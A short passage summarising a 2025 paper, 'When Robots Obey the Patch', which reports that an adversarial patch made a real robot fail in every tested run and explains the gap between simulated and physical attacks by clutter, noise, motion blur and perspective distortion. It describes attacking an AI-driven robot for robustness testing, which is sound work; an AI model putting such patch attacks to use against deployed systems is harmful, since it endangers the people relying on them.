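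*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a patch made a real robot fail in every run tested, but it also reports a performance gap between simulated and physical attacks. The paper attributes this gap to the physical videos, which have more clutter, noise and motion blur, and stronger perspective distortion. To close the gap, a tester would have to add these conditions to the simulated range, but clutter has no single scale on which to set a limit.
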